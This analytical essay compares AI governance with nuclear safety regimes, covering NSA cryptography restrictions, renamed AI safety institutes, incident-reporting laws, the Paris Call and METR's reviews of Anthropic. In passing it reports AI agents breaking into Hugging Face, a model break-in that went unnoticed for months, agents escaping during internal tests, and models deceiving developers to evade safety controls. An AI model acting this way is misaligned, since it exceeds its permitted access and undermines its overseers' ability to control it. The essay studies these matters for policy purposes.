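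The US government reacted very differently to later findings. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

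The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted any further research limited to a small team that worked closely with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and the companies have not confirmed a pause.

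Official warnings were also inconsistent. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

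In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies planned to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

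They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The statement did not mention a pause, and it agreed with critics that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency might see significant findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules. The restrictions could force companies to limit important research to American staff, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

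This looks like securitization in the wider sense, because the NSA acted without first persuading the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". The companies made these discoveries while testing their models, which is the most important point for the comparison with reactors. Unlike a test of a containment building, which does not produce a bomb design, a test of a model's ability to break codes can produce a way to break them.

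But cryptography is not typical of AI safety. Governments have long guarded code-breaking, and in the 1990s the United States tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption. Altman also described encryption as a special case. The NSA would probably have little interest in a test showing that a model flatters its users, but it might well be interested in tests of a model's hacking ability. VandeHei reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows.

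### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the 2012 Turing Award, accepts that companies should be careful about what they publish but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust encryption because independent researchers have spent decades trying to break it. She welcomes coordination with security agencies when a discovery threatens systems in use, but doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have long relied on open scrutiny for the reason she gives.

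A pause could erase much of the United States' lead. A source quoted by Geo News said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI models in general, so they may not apply to cryptography.

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery before it is made. If the companies cannot protect their work, a few months' delay could give banks and governments time to replace vulnerable encryption. That would justify a temporary pause much better than it would justify permanent clearances. The NSA also has its own interest, because seeing new weaknesses early would help it break foreign codes.

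Goldwasser's distinction would also apply to other AI safety research. Developers could keep testing for dangerous abilities and tell rivals that a danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it. But even then, rivals would learn from the warning that such abilities are worth searching for.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Many writers think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to help. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, summarizes their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also harder to detect than nuclear weapons, private companies do much of the AI research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

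Some of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with reactors instead of weapons. Private companies also ran many reactors, and people argued for decades about how dangerous reactors were. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is much harder to answer, because the exchange of safety advice after Chernobyl depended on knowledge with a narrow use.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and argues that the comparison can be useful even when the two fields are not very similar. She identifies three such uses:

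- **Concepts.** Ideas such as deterrence help people to describe competition over AI, including the ways in which it differs from the nuclear arms race.
- **Warnings.** The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason.
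- **Bold proposals.** Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, which makes it easier to discuss similar ideas for AI.

Hatz describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, with limited or unclear success. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Toby Ord concludes from this that developers should not delay safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them plenty of time before rivals catch up. This history is also a reason to doubt that the NSA could keep new code-breaking methods to itself for long.

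Hatz makes a good case that the comparison can be useful, but none of her three uses for it shows that governments could copy the separation between reactor safety and weapons. To copy it, AI would need to have, as nuclear power does, safety knowledge that rivals could share without giving up much military or commercial advantage. Her choice of works also favours the comparison, because she included only those that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Someone who thought the comparison was useless would have had little reason to write such a work.

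## The renaming of government AI safety institutes after 2024

In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, and so did the international network they belong to. These small government institutes test the most capable models and develop better tests. They can't license or ban models. Rivals can exchange safety knowledge only if someone on each side has the job of producing it. For reactors, regulators and plant operators did this work, and the IAEA brought many of them together. The institutes are the nearest public equivalent for AI.

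### Two institutes and a network

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park that China also attended. The British government said its institute would explore all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of it. The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them.

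Both institutes dealt with national security from early on. The British institute grew out of a taskforce whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In November 2024, the American institute set up a group with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for dangers to national security.

That same month, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member.

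### Britain chooses "security"

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that Kyle was taking the US government's position into account, although British ministers gave other reasons for the change.

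According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess the most advanced models.

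Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and, in a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. eWeek is more convincing on bias, because the government had named it as one of the institute's subjects in 2023. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other programmes in the same department were handling bias.

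But in the letter Kyle also kept the part of the old remit that matters most for AI safety. He wrote that dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country should not ignore this. His use of "security" therefore covers a system that escapes human control, roughly as if a nuclear agency had classified reactor accidents as a security matter.

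### The American change of June 2025

The American institute's priorities had begun to shift before it was renamed. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It gives the centre several tasks:

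- developing voluntary standards and guidelines for the security of AI systems;
- testing models, by agreement with their developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons;
- comparing American AI with that of adversaries, and searching the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour;
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

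The list does not include loss of control, which is easy to leave out when risks must be "demonstrable", since nobody has yet seen it happen on a large scale. The search for hidden malicious behaviour comes close to covering it, because a planted backdoor and a model that conceals its own aims call for similar tests. But Commerce assigned that search only for foreign systems.

### "Super Intelligence"

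On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order applies the new term to everything American law already called artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

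The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 60 days ended in late November, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still quoted the existing definition in early December.

Agencies mostly complied. NIST updated its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. Giella found both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on some department websites. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial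 intelligence".

The order also led to the American institute being renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

This change did not alter what the centre tests, but it could confuse diplomats. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would also cover spam filters. Negotiators of an agreement on "super intelligence" would first have to establish which of the two meanings each side accepted.

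### What happened to the work

The names are a poor guide to how each institute has developed. The British institute has grown, while the American one has stayed small and become less independent.

| | Before the change of name | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British remit | All risks, from bias to loss of control | Weapons, hacking, crime and loss of control |
| British budget | £100 million to start with | About eight times the American centre's |
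| American remit | Identify the risks of AI and advise on reducing them | National security risks, foreign models and competitiveness |
| American budget | About $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| American leadership | A permanent director | An acting director since July |
| American findings on particular models | Published | Publication halted |

In Britain, research on loss of control expanded after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend, with Canada's institute among its partners. In October 2026 the British institute published guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

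Some of the institute's work on social harm also survived. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that about a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or company, which is hard to describe as a security question. Bias is the only topic named in 2023 that clearly disappeared.

The American centre's best-known product after the change was a September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. Any developer could use the first finding to make its agents safer, but Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

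In 2026 the centre lost much of its independence. The first of its two directors that spring lasted only days, and the second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has been in charge since. Hsiao (2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*) reported in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Trump had just signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which provided for secret benchmarks and gave the government early access to new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

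By the autumn the centre was also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money.

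The centre still publishes methods but apparently no longer reports how particular American models performed, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October, Scale AI released a test of how far models could help with dangerous chemistry, developed through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The White House has been secretive about the rest of its testing as well. It refused to give key documents on its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses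 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The network drops both words

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A more likely reason is that "safety" had become awkward for the Americans and "security" would not have suited everyone else.

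Its work has become more technical. Before a summit in India in early 2026, members set out their points of agreement and open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul that summer and completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States was still contributing at least indirectly.

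The Canadian institute argued in a companion essay that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only details that would help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. American practice since June 2026 has been close to the opposite.

Several members have kept the name AI Safety Institute, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped the term. The Australian Department of Industry described an earlier meeting in Vancouver as a chance to advance "AI safety science". France had chosen a name containing *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security, two weeks before Britain's announcement.

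### China's counterpart

Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so someone reading a translated announcement in Chinese might not notice that Britain had renamed its AI safety institute.

In February 2025, the month Britain renamed its institute, leading Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as their country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a coalition set up largely to represent China in discussions abroad, and it does little testing itself. It has not joined the institutes' international network.

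Chinese experts have taken part in international work on AI safety in other ways. The British institute has housed the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report both before and after its change of name. The report is a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and China nominated an expert to its advisory panel. In April 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research. Singapore's good relations with China and the United States explain the meeting much better than the fact that its institute had kept "safety" in its name.

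### Protection at home or a closed door

The new names may have kept the institutes' work alive. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the American change as continuing the core mission, with support from both parties. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards and had reason to encourage the administration. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on the first day of his new term, and he could easily have closed the institute too.

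A bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) in June 2026 offers some further support for this view. It would put the body into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", so its drafters evidently thought "security" would help, or at least do no harm. But the centre's budget has not grown, and it lost its director and its public reports in the same year, so at best the language helped it to survive. Britain is weak evidence too, because its institute was already well funded when it was called a safety institute.

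The new names can also be read as marking a turn towards competition, which would make rivals harder to work with. Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, described the American change as a move from long-term risk and accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), saw the British partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The official texts partly support this reading. Kyle promised to share results with "our allies" and wanted the democratic world to maintain its leadership in AI, and Lutnick's centre is meant to assess "adversary" systems.

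Allies kept cooperating after the renaming. In 2025 OpenAI let both the British and the American institutes test its products for weaknesses after both had changed their names, and the network still meets. The new names can't have shut China out of the network, because China was never in it. If anything, a network for measurement would be easier for China to join than one of "safety institutes" allied with the United States. The IAEA benefited a good deal from calling its work technical. But the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, and there is no sign that anyone has invited China into the network.

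The halt to American reports probably does more damage than any of the name changes. Chinese developers can learn from published findings whether or not their government belongs to any international body, much as a Soviet engineer could learn about weapon locks from an American official's speech. The halt looks like securitization through routine administration. It came a year after the centre's first change of name, so the renaming did not directly cause it.

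A security body can also talk to a rival. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that Trump announced in October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Vinh Nguyen, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, listed dialogue with China among the task force's priorities (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The Treasury Secretary proposed the incident alerts between Washington and Beijing. In 1988, by contrast, the chairman of the American reactor regulator signed the safety agreement with Moscow, and the regulator's engineers then staffed much of the exchange. CAISSI, with $10 million a year and an acting director, would struggle to do the same.

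## Incident alerts, outside review and industry self-policing in AI

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Some laws make developers report accidents, some companies let outsiders review their safety work, and an industry association passes on warnings. All of this is new and much of it is voluntary.

### Who has to be told

AI laws require a company to warn an authority in a place where it does business, whereas the 1986 notification convention requires governments to warn other governments.

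The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

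California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

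OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' actions met the deception test. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the test, much as a government is the first to judge a nuclear accident under the 1986 convention.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Is a foreign government told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
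| 1986 notification convention | The responsible state | The IAEA and countries at risk | "Forthwith" | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days for code signatories | Only if the developer is from outside the EU |
| Californian law | The developer | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | Not required |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments | Each other | No deadline | Perhaps |

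The European and Californian reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they cannot help the people affected while it goes unnoticed, sometimes for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by one of its models in addition to the three the company announced in July. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected.

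Although an American developer that reports to the Commission is already informing a foreign authority, neither law requires anyone to warn other countries at risk. California can forward reports to the federal government, but its law has no procedure for warning Britain or China. The alert channel that the United States has proposed to China would fill part of this gap if the two governments ever set it up.

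### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, comes closest to a general promise of alerts between countries. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The specific terms are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They name no contact points and leave the classification of incidents for later.

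Two other passages address problems that the 2026 accidents exposed. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use, which matters because the agents escaped during internal tests. Governments recognize that their laws should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. After Chernobyl, the lack of clear rules on liability helped the Soviet Union avoid paying any compensation.

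The Canadian prime minister's copy of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's copy, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results, so officials were probably still editing the text after the leaders agreed to it.

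Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it is too weak to be effective.

A written notice may also be too slow for an accident that looks like an attack. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends crisis hotlines and agreed communication procedures for AI incidents, because leaders may have little time to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. It takes these ideas from efforts to prevent nuclear war, and they seem more useful in such a crisis than a report due in 15 days. A hotline would still work only if the other side believed the caller and the developer had already told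 its own government.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Companies agreed to outside review in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

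METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what such an auditor might see. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It based this on separate claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Nuclear operators have to make a similar structured argument, called a safety case, to build and run a plant (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

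METR published its first review of Anthropic's Risk Report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They did not watch anyone at the company work, as an IAEA team would at a nuclear plant.

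Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

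Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only small points of wording and method after the company commented. But readers cannot check one of the most worrying findings, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because METR based it partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its own report.

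METR's next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went deeper and raised the opposite problem. The reviewers studied extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

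WANO keeps its reviews from the public but lets other plants learn from them. Anthropic wanted to keep its information from other developers in particular, which are the organizations best placed to use it. The redacted material was about the speed of research, so lessons about ordinary safety failures might be easier to share.

### Is METR a real check?

The reviewers have criticized some of what Anthropic wrote. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to publish a revised version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

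Since 15 October, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions whether METR's oversight is enough. It argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges the ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies.

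The strongest point is that embedded evaluators lack the authority of the bank supervisors to whom Dario Amodei compared them. Regulators place those supervisors inside banks, and the banks can't remove them. METR has more freedom to publish than a WANO team, but if Anthropic ignored its advice, METR could do little except make that public.

An outside reviewer also depends on what the company records and discloses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors. The public learned of this only when the company published the report, about four months after the gap ended.

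### An association without inspectors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research and publishes advice on testing and managing risks. In March 2025 it announced that all six members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

This resembles WANO's exchange of incident reports, but the Forum does not send engineers from one company to review another, which is WANO's other main activity. Its agreement also covers only part of the industry. None of the six companies was Chinese. Hugging Face was not among them either, so a confidential warning from OpenAI to the others would not have reached the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

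A body modelled on INPO or WANO would need reviewers who know how to run a frontier laboratory but can be trusted with a competitor's secrets. Nuclear operators could mostly recruit reviewers from each other, because a visitor who learned how a plant scheduled its maintenance could hardly take its business. But an OpenAI engineer who watched Anthropic train a model might learn something worth a great deal of money. Companies could also face problems under competition law if they agreed on when to release their products.

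A single outside reviewer would avoid some of this. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett considered the idea in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Scholefield, Martin and Barten review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). In one version, several developers would use the same auditor and all agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests for dangerous abilities. This would go further than WANO, which has never had the power to make all its members stop when one plant fails a review.

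AI companies have already tried a shared reviewer without that power. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The pilot shows that competitors will admit the same outside reviewer. It did not include a private meeting like INPO's, where chief executives see how each company has done, though that might be the easiest part to copy.

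### Hostages or competitors?

The evidence from 2026 suggests that one AI developer's failure can harm its competitors, as a nuclear operator's can, but that competitors can also gain from it.

Public opinion gives AI companies the most in common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who are worried about AI in general may not care much which company caused the next accident. But neither poll measured how the July accidents changed opinion, and people can distrust the industry while continuing to use its products.

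OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the European Commission later questioned both companies. But Anthropic had break-ins of its own to explain, so the Commission's questions don't show that an innocent company suffered for OpenAI's accident. So far no government seems to have stopped an AI company from operating because of an accident at another.

Insurance gives AI developers little reason to police each other, because they have no equivalent of the pool that links American reactor owners. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions may leave careful and careless companies equally exposed, whereas premiums based on safety would reward the careful ones.

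Competition for customers works against self-policing in AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, some people worried that business would go to Chinese developers. Customers can often switch to another AI model much more easily than a town can replace its power station. A company with a good safety record may therefore hope to profit from a competitor's accident, unless it is so bad that governments restrict the whole industry.

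Developers also use safety as a reason to stay ahead. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled this and two other matters better, but argued that it can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. His argument has some merit, since customers and regulators pay more attention to a leading company. But if a developer accepts this argument, it has little reason to help a competitor catch up, even by sharing a method that would make both companies' models safer.

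A catastrophe at one frontier developer would probably hurt them all, but after a smaller accident they would mostly remain competitors. Unlike WANO's founders, AI companies have only seen accidents that did little lasting harm to their business. Their common interest may also be weaker across borders. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A Chinese company might therefore lose less public support at home after an American accident than another American company would.

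### Proposals for an international body

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments took less than a year to adopt the emergency conventions in 1986, but they started with the IAEA's guidelines and staff and didn't have to agree on independent oversight.

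Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could end up in the hands of a few countries and companies. Zeng and colleagues list the proposal among China's contributions and want the United Nations at the centre of any global system. Like the early IAEA, such a body would probably put spreading the technology well ahead of policing it. That might attract poorer countries, but the United States is unlikely to welcome a Chinese-led organization while restricting chip exports to China.

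The G7 has done little to fill the gap. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, the G7 discussed incident sharing in 2026, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the group's own reporting framework for AI developers.

Many researchers also look to the IAEA, though usually to its safeguards more than its safety work. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share benefits and monitor national rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This restriction is attractive because some steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, fewer than make most controlled nuclear goods. But it builds on American export controls, and Belfield also suggests in the same paper a joint AI project led by the United States in which agreements with adversaries come last, whereas adversaries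 took part in nuclear safety cooperation from the start after Chernobyl.

Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The IAEA has never had the authority to halt a reactor. Tests may also not be good enough yet to support such a decision, since Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls for a body similar in function to the IAEA to support controls built into chips. These controls could help with open-weight models, which reviewers working inside a developer's offices cannot track after release.

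All three proposals would require more than governments accepted in 1986 or 1994, and the two countries with the most capable models have not joined even the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not join it either, but they signed the White House accord, so they accepted outside auditors at home while avoiding the international promise to share warnings. No Chinese developer has joined either agreement.
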